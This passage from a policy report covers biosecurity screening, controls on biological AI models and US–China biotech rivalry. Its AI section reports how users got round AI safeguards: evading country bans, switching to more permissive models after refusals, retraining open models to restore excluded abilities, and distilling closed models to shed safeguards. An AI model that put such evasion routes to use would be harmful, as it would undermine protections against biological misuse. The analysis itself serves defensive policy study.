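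The European Commission makes the same argument in its proposal, published by the Council of the EU. It wrote that divergent or missing national rules on screening raise compliance costs, leave companies competing on unequal terms and weaken prevention. A company that sells in several countries may well prefer one strict rule to many different ones. The Commission has put its biosecurity rules in a law designed to make European biotechnology more competitive, so it evidently sees no conflict between biosecurity and competitiveness.

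National politicians may be harder to persuade. OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reports that all parties in the Austrian debate supported the Biotech Act's general aims, but one speaker opposed new bureaucratic obstacles and another cited a warning from Austria's regional governments about transferring powers to Brussels. Neither objection was specifically about screening, but both could be used to weaken it.

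Who bears the cost of screening depends on which suppliers and sales the law covers. S. 3741 covers suppliers with American customers, so it treats domestic and foreign suppliers alike. NTI wants Congress to include sales to foreign customers as well. This would be safer, but it would put more of the burden on American firms, which could lose those customers to suppliers that do not screen.

Hopkins notes that American conditions on market access may spread screening abroad through economic incentives instead of multilateral diplomacy. This is plausible for suppliers that want to sell to American buyers, and it does not require consensus in Geneva. The *Hindustan Times* article suggests that India could even profit by selling affordable screening maintenance to laboratories at home and in other developing countries. But the November policy gives a foreign supplier no reason to seek certification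 unless it wants to sell to federally funded American laboratories. China has a large domestic market for DNA, so some of its suppliers could ignore the American rules. The Chinese government might also see a list of dangerous sequences controlled by an American agency as another way for the United States to set the terms of trade.

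## Controls on AI models that design biology

Synthesis screening stops a dangerous design only when someone tries to buy the DNA. Controls on AI models act earlier, by limiting who can produce such a design or get help with the laboratory work that follows. Whether they are justified depends on how much AI helps, which may differ greatly between a novice and a government with laboratories, money and trained staff. Most published experiments have tested novices.

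### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these experiments, which took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them could use the best language models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The other 76 had only the ordinary internet. Both groups received safety rules and a short course on using language models, but no other training.

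The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three, a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did somewhat better on parts of the work. In it, 68.8 per cent grew cells, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and its members generally got further before they failed. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

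The headline figures are less reassuring than they appear. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. The organisers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. The models tested are now more than a year old.

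The trial provides almost no evidence about states. A government programme would employ people who can already grow cells and assemble DNA, so they would need little of the help the trial measured. But Hong and colleagues point out that experts may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask precise questions and recognise wrong answers.

Computer-based tests give more alarming results than laboratory trials. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews a 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on written and computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. In another test, the best model correctly answered 43.8 per cent of difficult questions about virology laboratory problems, while virologists scored 22.1 per cent in their own specialities. SecureBio, an organisation that tracks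 such tests, reports that frontier models have outscored human experts. According to one analysis in the review, laboratory trials understate the danger because practical skill is less of a barrier than most people assume. Repeating the 2025 trial with current models would be the best way to test this claim.

### Experts with a design tool

In 2025 Samuel King and colleagues at the Arc Institute, Stanford University and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center used the AI models Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The models learn from DNA sequences roughly as a language model learns from text. The researchers wanted viruses that could fight a common bacterial infection, according to *AI Generates Viral Genomes*. They used one small, well-studied phage as a template and obtained 16 new ones that worked. Ambassador Meyer may have been referring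 to this experiment when he told BWC delegates about AI-designed viruses in August 2026.

Later work shows that the method is still limited. Black and colleagues, as summarised by Chan and colleagues, found that Evo 2 could produce working phage genomes only when they were fairly close to known ones. Other researchers found that its longer sequences do not reproduce the large-scale organisation of natural genomes. Nobody has published a case of a new, AI-designed human pathogen working in the laboratory. A dangerous virus would have to spread between people and make them ill, and novelty alone does not give it either ability. Building and testing large pieces of DNA is also slow and expensive, as Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year* notes.

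King's team resembled a state laboratory more closely than the novices in Massachusetts did, since it had skilled people, equipment and time to discard failures. Chan and colleagues expect AI to help states less than beginners in relative terms, but they warn that even a modest improvement for states could matter more in absolute terms. In an invented example, AI doubles a novice's chance of making a weapon from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, and raises a state's chance from 50 to 60 per cent. The novice's chance grows more in proportion, but the state's rises by ten percentage points, a hundred times the novice's increase. No experiment could supply real figures, because no government would let researchers test AI's effect on its weapons programme.

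### Thresholds and the September 2026 misuse report

The companies that build frontier models set capability thresholds and promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. Anthropic's risk report, for example, treats help with producing known chemical and biological weapons as a separate threat with its own list of protections. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company's 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user in dangerous research. The company can no longer give the same assurance about its current models, so it has restricted a wide range of dual-use biology on the most capable ones.

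That uncertainty is a reasonable ground for caution, but it does not show that the models can help a state build a weapon. An earlier assessment of the whole field, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, similarly concluded that developers' tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, largely because the tests revealed so little. Epoch AI's researchers still thought Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its protections.

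As far as Anthropic knows, the September report is the first in which a company has published suspected cases from its own platform. It describes five cases, all involving working scientists who had got round the company's ban on users in certain countries.

| Research | Connection to a state | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus spread better and escape immunity | The work was to take place at a military research institute | Blocked the grant application at first |
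| Adapting bird flu to mammals | None described, though the institution was credible | Kept the user on the weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help |
| Immune evasion in relatives of the smallpox virus | State-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities | Allowed a model to draft a grant application in about an hour |
| Cataloguing and redesigning venom toxins | State-supported programme | Let most of the work through |
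| Redesigning other toxins | National research programme | Let most of the work through |

Anthropic wrote in its report that it could not determine whether the research had a legitimate purpose, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, and the company does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. Governments fund much ordinary biology, so a state grant is weak evidence of harmful intent. In 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them civilian science.

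The users' concealment is also ambiguous, because a cancer researcher in a country where Anthropic does not sell its service would have to hide their location too. The need to hide a location does not easily explain why the scientist in the fifth case asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports for the national programme. A weapons scientist would do that, but a scientist on a secret biodefence project might too.

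The report shows that some researchers with state funding want American models for sensitive work and will go to some trouble to get them. It doesn't show how common this is, because Anthropic chose the cases and sees only its own customers. Anthropic understandably withheld the names of the countries and institutions because exposure could harm the scientists, so outsiders cannot check its account. A state serious about secrecy would probably avoid a foreign company's servers and run a model on its own computers. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Google has reported one incident, in which a user tried to write a guide to developing a biological weapon. Such an open request suggests an amateur more than a government.

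### Leaving out or locking up the data

Developers can make it harder for a model to learn dangerous biology by leaving the relevant data out of its training. The developers of Evo 2, which was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, did something similar for the version that anyone can download. This control requires no identity checks or monitoring once the model is public.

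But anyone who has a copy of an open model can train it further. Chan and colleagues report that doing so with some of the missing data restored a modest ability to assess variants of a human virus. Excluding the data also removes knowledge that vaccine developers could use. Because retraining takes skill, data and effort, the exclusion can still stop casual misuse by novices, but it is a poor defence against a state, which has all three. Some researchers are trying to build models that resist retraining, though Epoch AI warns that there may be technical limits to securing a model once users have a copy.

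A related idea is to control the data instead of the model. Most biological data would stay open, but a small part, such as measurements of how specific changes make a virus more dangerous, would go only to approved laboratories. This would work best for unpublished results, because nobody can take back the genomes already in public databases. New laboratory measurements are also scarcer than sequences, and progress in biological AI seems to depend more on data than on computing power.

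Nobody knows whether restricting access to pathogen data would work. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* explains that because all living things share ancestors, a model may learn patterns from harmless organisms that also apply to dangerous ones. If dangerous abilities come mainly from data on pathogens, restricting a few datasets would reduce the risk and leave most research alone. If a model can acquire the same abilities from data on pathogens' distant relatives, the restriction would inconvenience scientists for little benefit. Experiments could settle this before governments build a permit system. Whatever the results, a state with its own high-containment laboratories could produce its own data.

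### Testing before release

Developers can test a model for dangerous abilities before deciding whether to release it and with what protections. They give it exam questions, ask specialists to try to misuse it, or run trials with people, as Hong and colleagues did. Such testing is now standard for frontier language models but rare for other models, although the developers of Evo 2 did it.

A model that fails an easy test of dangerous capability is probably safe, but passing a hard one does not show that it would help a real attacker. Most tests also examine one system at a time. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a general-purpose model operating specialised biological tools may have abilities that neither the model nor the tools have alone. Even a cautious developer of a protein model cannot test it with every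 language model that someone may later connect to it.

Chan and colleagues want developers to report results separately for different groups of users, because a finding about novices may not hold for experts. Developers could test how much a model helps skilled biologists with harmless problems. They would still have to guess how the results carry over to a state programme, but these tests would be a better basis for that guess than a trial of undergraduates.

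### Managed access

Under managed access, the developer keeps the model on its own computers and checks people before they use the sensitive parts. NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* describes a framework for sorting tools by risk, offering different levels of access, and verifying that users are legitimate. After its five cases, Anthropic concluded that trusted-user programmes were "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". It would combine these programmes with filters on the most dangerous material, and it says other companies have taken similar steps.

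Checking users works best against people who cannot show a good reason for their request. A state laboratory can show a respectable address, published papers and a stated medical purpose. Many scientists at the Soviet Biopreparat institutes did not know what their work was for, so honest answers from an applicant there would not have revealed the weapons programme. Managed access can still help, because the developer sees what an approved user does over several months and can withdraw permission. Few biological tools work this way, and only 3.8 per cent of the models in Epoch AI's 2024–26 survey are available solely through a remote connection that the developer controls.

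Managed access also makes it hard for outsiders to tell a biosecurity control from an attempt to keep a lead in biotechnology. Anthropic's ban on users in certain countries keeps its models away from military laboratories there, but also from hospitals and drug companies. Under Article X of the BWC, developing countries already question the motives for refused exports, and they could question refused accounts in the same way. A developer could answer them better if it applied the same published criteria to applicants everywhere and let rejected applicants appeal.

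### Refusals and monitoring

Frontier developers also control what a model will answer. Classifiers, which are programs that check requests and replies, block those in forbidden areas, and staff look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. These controls worked as intended in the bird flu case. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but had to use old models that Anthropic thinks gave little scientific help.

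The toxin cases went differently because Anthropic had designed its classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential. Experts who study new compounds fall outside that purpose. The company concedes that in highly technical areas no classifier can allow all the beneficial work and stop all the harmful work, since both may involve the same questions.

Users can also switch to another company's model. After Anthropic closed the accounts connected with the mosquito-borne virus, the operators of the platform behind them returned within days and used more permissive models from other companies for requests that Claude would refuse. Claude later helped to edit papers from the same research. A careful AI company therefore faces much the same problem as a careful DNA supplier, since refusing a customer may just send them to a competitor.

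Unlike refusals, monitoring can give authorities new information. Anthropic learned about research that no inspector had visited and that governments may not have known about, and it passed its findings on to the authorities. The company argues that AI providers will increasingly see things that governments and international bodies cannot. Such information sounds valuable for a treaty without inspectors, but it belongs to a private company in one of the rival countries. Foreign scientists who learn that Americans are reading their requests have a strong reason to switch to a model made in their own country, and more effective monitoring will make them switch sooner.

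### The designers' pledge of 2024

In March 2024, a group of scientists who design proteins with AI published voluntary commitments, which well over a hundred scientists eventually signed. The signatories promised, among other things, to assess the risks of their tools and to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The second promise is more specific than anything in the Tianjin Guidelines, since a university could check it against its invoices.

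Nobody is required to check whether signatories keep the pledge, and the people most likely to sign are the least likely to cause trouble. The pledge may still influence others. A laboratory head who has signed can tell a doctoral student to use careful suppliers, which then gain customers. There is little sign so far that the promise to assess risks has changed the field as a whole. Only 2.5 per cent of the biological models released after September 2024 came with a documented risk assessment. Some signatories may have assessed their tools without publishing the results, and many of the models came from people who never signed.

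### Who makes the models, and how many have safeguards

*Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, an Epoch AI survey commissioned by Sentinel Bio, covers 1,196 models, including frontier language models. Only 3.2 per cent of them have any documented safeguard. The share is 95 per cent among frontier language models and 1.4 per cent, or about 17 models, among the rest.

The two groups also use different protections. Most of the protected language models filter requests or answers during use, but only about one of the 17 biological models does. The rest rely on changes made during or after training, such as leaving out data. These changes remain when the model is published, though a skilled user can sometimes undo them. The exact percentages should be read with some caution because the survey did not assess whether the safeguards work and a language model extracted most of the data,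 although Epoch AI's staff checked every reported safeguard by hand.

The low figure is less alarming because most of these models would be of no use to an attacker. A tool that predicts whether a drug will dissolve, for example, needs no biosecurity controls. It matters more whether the dangerous tools have them. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced. They placed 13 in their "Red" category of highest concern, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Chan and colleagues report that 61.5 per cent of the tools of greatest concern, presumably eight of the 13, were fully open source. The assessors found no relation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely its makers shared it. This suggests that developers do not consider misuse when they decide what to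 publish.

The United States and China together produce most of the models in Epoch AI's survey. Britain, Canada, Germany and Switzerland produce far fewer, and many other countries contribute a few each. Universities make most of the models, but companies make most of the best-known ones. About 29 per cent of the models with a known origin came from organisations in more than one country.

### What one country can control

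The United States could regulate its frontier language models fairly effectively, since only a handful of companies train them, at enormous cost. It could not regulate biological design tools the same way, because a university department or almost any government can afford to train many of them. Most are small, and the least demanding in Epoch AI's survey needed roughly one day on a single graphics processor. Even the largest cost only millions of dollars to train and used about a hundredth of the computation of a frontier language model.

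Most tools do not need training from scratch. About one in five models in the survey were adapted from an existing model, and 58 of them build on a single family of protein models, ESM-2. Developers have published the weights of about 23 per cent of all the models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who wants to run the model needs them. No government can recall them once they are public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes this point about open-weight AI in general and adds that users can adapt such models to remove their safeguards.

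Developers can also copy the abilities of closed models through distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic says it has disrupted distillation campaigns by seven laboratories in China since February 2026. According to its own research, a model trained this way can acquire dangerous biological abilities even when the copied answers contain little biology, and it does not inherit Claude's safeguards. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and gains if governments treat copying as a security threat, so independent confirmation would be useful.

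An American rule restricting design tools would immediately bind American scientists, while foreign scientists could keep using the tools they already had. This gives every government a reason to wait for the others to act. National rules would still have some use, since many of the best-known tools come from the United States and an American rule could cover new tools before their release.

### The case for openness

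The benefits of open release are a stronger argument for it than the claim that control is futile. Drug and vaccine researchers build on one another's models, so many tools derive from the same few. A small laboratory in Kenya or Peru can run a downloaded protein model without permission from a company in California, and it can keep its own data private. This is close to the exchange of equipment and information that states promised in Article X of the BWC. If only a few companies and governments held the best tools, other states would have to rely on them, even on issues where trust is low.

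Openness also helps researchers find mistakes. Because researchers had access to Evo 2, they could show that leaving data out of its training was a weak protection. A rival is less likely to worry about a tool that everybody can examine than about one that a defence ministry keeps to itself, although publishing a tool does not show how a government intends to use it.

Not every tool has to be open. Mistakenly releasing a tool is a more serious error than mistakenly restricting one, because only the restriction can be reversed. The RAND assessment suggests that the conflict over openness may be smaller than the argument about principle implies. If about eight tools are both highly worrying and fully open, future tools like them could go through managed access while more than a thousand others stayed as they are. It would be difficult to agree on who draws up the list of restricted tools, and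 to keep it short. RAND has now set up an observatory to track the tools as they change.

### International proposals

NTI's AIxBio Global Forum brings together specialists from several countries to discuss the risks of biological AI and how to manage them. It can spread a common vocabulary and model rules, such as NTI's managed-access framework, before governments commit to positions. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes a similar meeting of about 25 experts that RAND and NTI held alongside the 2025 AI summit in Paris. Such groups cannot bind developers, so their influence depends on whether companies and governments take up their ideas. Companies and governments are more likely to adopt a technical standard that they helped write.

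The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, a law that requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Peppin et al. (2025) note that biological risks come up in that context. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. This includes examining whether a model could help someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, and putting safeguards in place before selling it in Europe. Companies that do not sign the code are still bound by the Act, wherever they have their headquarters.

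The code's main gap is in specialised biology. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the highest figure for a biological model in Epoch AI's survey is about 10²⁴. A tool that only designs proteins may not count as general-purpose at all. European officials can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but they would first have to know about it. President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded, had set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That threshold would have covered the largest biological models, but not the small tools that a university can train in a day. A rule based on what a tool can do would suit biology better than one based on training compute, but somebody would have to test each tool.

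Government testers could do some of that work. In November 2024 Britain, the United States, Japan, the EU and six other members launched an international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. Some, including Britain's, are now called security institutes. Members of the network can compare methods and run joint tests, so that a developer would not have to satisfy ten different examiners. Biology tests are among the hardest to share, because a realistic test may contain the information it is meant to protect, and governments seldom give such material even to friendly governments. China, which makes more biological models than any country except perhaps the United States, was not a founding member.

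## American and Chinese policies to lead in biotechnology

The United States and China produce most of the world's biological design tools, and both governments want their companies to lead in the drugs, materials and machines that these tools help create. The BWC allows its members to compete for that lead, provided their purposes are peaceful or protective. Since 2025, each country has also added restrictions on what foreigners, particularly those from the other country, can buy, own or fund. Officials on both sides defend the restrictions on grounds of national security, which can include concerns about both biological weapons and shortages of cancer drugs.

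### The American plan

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) as an independent body to review the field, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). In its April 2025 report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, NSCEB said that China had made biotechnology a priority for 20 years and was "quickly ascending to biotechnology dominance". It said the United States had three years to act or risk falling behind for good.

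The commission asked the government for at least $15 billion over five years, mainly to attract private investment. At $3 billion a year, that is about half the 2023 revenue of the Chinese manufacturer WuXi AppTec. The plan aimed to "make America innovate faster, and slow China down". To speed up American innovation, the commission proposed a White House biotechnology office, an investment fund, shared plants where companies could test large-scale production, and simpler rules for familiar products. To slow China, it wanted Congress to bar government suppliers from using certain Chinese companies and to prevent China from obtaining bulk American biological data.

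The commission was not consistent about who was ahead. Its chair and vice chair wrote that the United States was falling behind in key areas. Elsewhere the commission warned that China might soon overtake the United States, and claimed that America had more biotechnology patents, companies and Nobel Prize winners than any other country. These claims could all be true if China led in manufacturing and the United States in invention, but then a single three-year deadline for the whole field looks more like a political judgement than a measurement. Congress had also asked the commission how to advance American leadership, which gave the commission a reason to stress the danger of losing that lead.

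The US government has done some of the damage since then. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) notes that the commission finished its work before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in biomedical research funding and pushed a quarter of the drug regulator's staff out of government. Members of Congress introduced a bill to carry out some of the recommendations, as McKenzie (2025) reported in *Federal Commission Calls for Multibillion-dollar Biotech Funding Boost*. But the clearest results in law so far are restrictions on China, not the $15 billion in funding the commission called for.

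### What Washington has restricted

In January 2025 the Commerce Department put export controls on advanced flow cytometers, which measure many features of single cells, and on certain mass spectrometers, which analyse whole proteins (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology*, 2025). Cancer researchers use both instruments, and neither makes pathogens. The department was worried about the large, detailed sets of biological data they produce, and said that some countries wanted to use such technology for "asymmetric military advantage", according to WilmerHale's *BIS Increases Export Controls on Key Biotech Equipment* (2025). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New export controls on laboratory instruments to address biotech risks* connects the rule to AI and biological design tools. The rule therefore restricts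 a source of training data, which AI developers in biology seem to lack more than computing power.

With some exceptions, a Justice Department rule of April 2025 bars Americans from deals that would give companies in China and five other countries genetic data on more than 100 Americans.

In December 2025 Trump signed the BIOSECURE Act as section 851 of the annual defence act, after an earlier version failed in Congress. According to Baker McKenzie's *United States* (2026), the law restricts federal purchases and grants that involve the products or services of a "biotechnology company of concern". A university could not use a federal grant to buy a listed company's DNA sequencer, for example. The 2024 bill named five companies, including WuXi AppTec and the sequencing company BGI. The final law names none, according to Ropes & Gray's *BIOSECURE Act Enacted* (2026). A company is covered if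 it works in biotechnology and appears on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, or if the White House budget office designates it separately.

The law takes effect slowly. The budget office must publish its first list by 18 December 2026. According to Tiber Creek Group's *Fiscal Year 2026 NDAA* (2025), it then has 180 days to issue guidance, officials have a year after that to rewrite the purchasing rules, and the ban applies to companies on the Pentagon's list 60 days later. If every office uses all its time, the ban begins in the second half of 2028 and existing contracts can continue until about 2033, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). NSCEB's three years would run out before the ban began.

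The delay reflects how much American companies need Chinese manufacturers. When their trade group surveyed 124 drug companies in 2024, 79 per cent had at least one product or contract with a Chinese manufacturer, and about half said moving production of a drug already on sale could take two to eight years. NSCEB described the same 79 per cent as companies that "depend on" Chinese contractors, which overstates the finding because one small contract was enough to count.

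WuXi AppTec's case also shows that American courts can limit the campaign. The Pentagon put the company on its military list on 8 June 2026, alleging indirect state ownership and indirect links to the Chinese armed forces. The company denied this and sued three days later. In August a federal judge found that the company would probably win and temporarily blocked the listing, and in November the Pentagon removed it. The case continues, and the Pentagon may list the company again on other grounds.

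The most sweeping American measure, a ban on American investment in Chinese biotechnology, is still a proposal. The Treasury proposed it on 22 October 2026. The defence act that contained BIOSECURE provides the legal basis, since it also covers controls on American investment in foreign technology. Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Treasury Department And China's MOFCOM Propose Restrictions On Biotechnology Transactions* (2026) describes the proposal's definition of biotechnology as very broad because it could cover companies that use biology to develop conventional pills. National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* (2026) says the definition could also cover biofuels and self-repairing materials.

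The Treasury has asked for comments by 7 December on whether to narrow the rule to advanced biotechnology. It concedes that the restrictions could harm public health or American businesses, according to BioSpace's *US explores China biotech restrictions, exempts licensing deals*. John Crowley, who heads the American biotechnology industry's trade group, responded, "We cannot restrict our way to success." Holland & Knight's *Outbound And Down* (2026) notes that the existing investment rules already prohibit certain investments in AI systems trained mainly on biological sequences once the training uses 10²⁴ computing operations. Only the largest biological models reach that threshold.

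A week after the Treasury's announcement, the United States banned imports from BGI and two affiliates under a law against forced labour in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations* (Tang, 2026, Boston 25 News) reports that the Department of Homeland Security accused the companies of supporting genetic testing that helps the authorities to monitor ethnic minorities. BGI denied using forced labour, and China's commerce ministry called the ban "political manipulation" (Tang, 2026). The forced-labour law covers many industries besides biotechnology, but Congress had also tried to exclude BGI by name, so the ban alone does not show whether the United States acted out of concern for human rights or to weaken a competitor.

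### China's plan and its own restrictions

In March 2026, China adopted its fifteenth five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030. The plan lists biomedicine among the "strategic emerging industries" that receive priority, and biomanufacturing, the use of living cells to make products, among the industries of the future (China Daily, 2026). In the English translation by the EU-funded project EUCLERA, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the chapter on both groups is in the part about building a modern industrial system. The plan therefore presents them as economic policy, although a military programme would be unlikely to appear there. *China's 15th Five-Year Plan Raises the Stakes in Biomanufacturing*, from the trade publication Green Chemicals Blog, predicts that the industry ministry will issue a separate plan covering AI applications and advanced bioreactors, the vessels in which companies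 grow cells.

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, bans the development and possession of biological weapons and lists the healthy development of biotechnology among its aims. It sorts biotechnology research by risk and allows only organisations legally established in China to do high- and medium-risk research, after approval or registration. The rules on human genetic resources, which the health commission tightened in November 2026, keep Chinese samples and data under state control. NSCEB recommended that the United States treat biological data as strategically important "as China already does".

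On 16 October 2026, six days before the Treasury's announcement, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, five of them in biomedicine, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the proposal would stop Chinese companies from selling foreigners ownership of their basic methods for making cell and gene therapies or a class of drugs that switch genes off. Companies could still license those methods and make drugs for foreign customers, but they would need a government licence to export techniques for finding entirely new targets for such drugs. Although the list is only a draft, companies have had to register exports of all the technologies on it since the day the ministries announced it.

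In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, Chinese analysts called the revision routine. They said that China used to rely on imported technology and now exports its own, so it has to prevent "the outflow of core technologies". ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) instead describes the revision as a search for new ways to pressure other countries, now that they are reducing their dependence on Chinese rare earths. The two readings are compatible, because keeping valuable technology at home also gives a government something to withhold in a dispute, whether or not that was the aim.

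| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| National goal | Commission's advice to spend $15 billion and slow China down | Five-year plan that favours biomedicine and biomanufacturing |
| Foreign companies | No federal money for listed companies' products, from about 2028 | Only organisations established in China may do riskier research |
| Investment and ownership | Proposed ban on American investment in Chinese biotechnology | Proposed ban on selling certain drug-making methods abroad |
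| Genetic data | Limits on bulk transfers to six countries | State approval before samples or data leave |
| Licensing of individual drugs | Exempt from the proposed ban | Exempt from the proposed ban |

Both governments left the most profitable part of the relationship alone. A bill before Congress would extend American screening to licensing deals as well.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research changes a pathogen so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease, usually to learn how a natural outbreak might develop. Trump's order of 5 May 2025 ended federal funding for dangerous research of this kind in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries with inadequate oversight. It also required agencies to suspend such federally funded research in the United States until a new policy was ready.

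The domestic suspension is restraint in the ordinary sense, because American laboratories give up work they could do. The restrictions on funding research abroad mix safety with rivalry. A government has good reason not to fund risky experiments it cannot supervise, and Trump blames such experiments for the COVID-19 pandemic. But the order makes most other countries' eligibility depend on their oversight and excludes China regardless of its oversight, so a Chinese laboratory could not qualify by becoming safer.

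Withdrawing American funding does not stop the research. A Chinese institute can continue with Chinese funds, and American officials lose the chance to set conditions and ask for reports. But Russia's complaint about Ukraine showed how easily a rival can use American support for a foreign laboratory as grounds for an accusation.

China's October draft would ban the export of technology for gain-of-function changes to pathogens, and the exemptions for licensing and drug development would not apply, according to National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). Unlike the American order, the draft would not restrict research within the country. But it might do more to stop dangerous methods from spreading, because the American order controls only federal money.

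Both governments have already acted separately to keep at least some of this research from crossing the border, so they might give up little by jointly promising not to share the most dangerous methods with anyone. But neither would learn from such a promise what happens in the other's military laboratories.

### The Australia Group and commercial advantage

The Australia Group began in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Its members agree on common lists of pathogens, toxins, chemicals and equipment, such as fermenters, that could help a weapons programme. Each government decides for itself whether to license a sale. The arrangement is not a treaty and creates no legal duty, but members consult one another before approving a sale that another member has refused, so that one country does not profit from another's refusal.

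That last rule makes the controls work, because without it a buyer refused by one seller could try another, as buyers can with DNA suppliers that do not screen. Buyers outside the group can see the arrangement as a cartel. China and Iran raised similar objections during the protocol talks, and importing states still raise them under the BWC.

The charge that controls serve commercial advantage is more plausible for some controls than for others. A large fermenter can grow an agent for a weapon, so a seller has a security reason to ask who wants it. The link to weapons is less direct for an instrument that collects data on cells, and weaker still for a company that develops ordinary pills. The charge has become more plausible as American controls have moved from equipment for making agents towards the general ability to invent. NSCEB's stated aim of slowing China strengthens it further, though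 NSCEB is a commission that advises Congress, and the aim is not the Australia Group's.

The Treasury's exemption for licensing raises a similar doubt, because if American money for Chinese drug companies endangers national security, licence fees should matter as well as shareholdings. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) gives a partial answer, which is that the controls also target the intangible benefits that often accompany American investment and help companies succeed. An investor may bring contacts and management advice, while a licensee mostly pays for a molecule. But the exemption also protects deals that American drug companies want.

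China's position has changed now that it has technology of its own to protect. Apart from the entry on pathogens, its draft biomedical controls have no obvious connection with weapons, and Akin notes that the list is separate from China's regime for dual-use goods. A poorer country that wanted to buy a Chinese cell-therapy method could object to these controls on the same grounds that China has objected to the Australia Group.

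### Who is ahead

Licensing deals are the most striking evidence of China's strength in biotechnology. When a Chinese company discovers a promising drug, it often sells a foreign company the right to develop it. Such deals came to about $136 billion in 2025, according to Legal 500, and Li (2026), in *Record Chinese biotech out-licensing meets rising US scrutiny*, reported a new record in July 2026. These totals usually include payments due only if a drug succeeds, so companies may never pay much of the money. The deals also show that many Chinese companies still need foreign partners to reach the richest markets. An industry adviser cited by BioSpace contrasts China's large share of licensing with a rise in mergers and acquisitions among American companies.

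American companies rely on WuXi AppTec for manufacturing, and NSCEB says they would need at least eight years to replace it. But the company earned about two-thirds of its revenue from American customers in early 2025, so a break would hurt both sides. It mostly makes products that other companies own, so its size is a poor measure of who invents the most.

Counts of clinical trials and scientific papers measure activity more than success. A trial of 20 patients counts as much as one of 2,000, and many trials test copies of existing drugs or small improvements on them. Ranking countries by total papers favours those with many researchers, and ranking them by most-cited papers depends on whom scientists choose to cite. Neither ranking includes research that companies or armies keep secret.

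Growth figures can also mislead. NSCEB says that Chinese spending on drug research rose 400-fold in a decade, but that increase reflects the low starting point more than the present level. It also cites a Chinese company, BioMap, that built what it calls the largest AI model for the life sciences, though a larger model is not necessarily more useful. The American strengths that the commission lists, such as patents and Nobel Prizes, mostly reflect past work. These measures do not show which country could build a better biological weapon, but they suggest that China is gaining quickly and is already important as a manufacturer and a source of new drugs, while the United States has deeper capital markets and a longer record of invention.

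### Is it an arms race?

The United States and China are economic rivals, but their contest is not an arms race, in which two states build up military power in response to each other. Both governments also had reasons to act that did not depend on the other's latest step. China's draft export rules and the US Treasury's proposal came six days apart, but Trump had told the Treasury in February 2025 to consider biotechnology, and Congress passed the law underlying the proposal that December.

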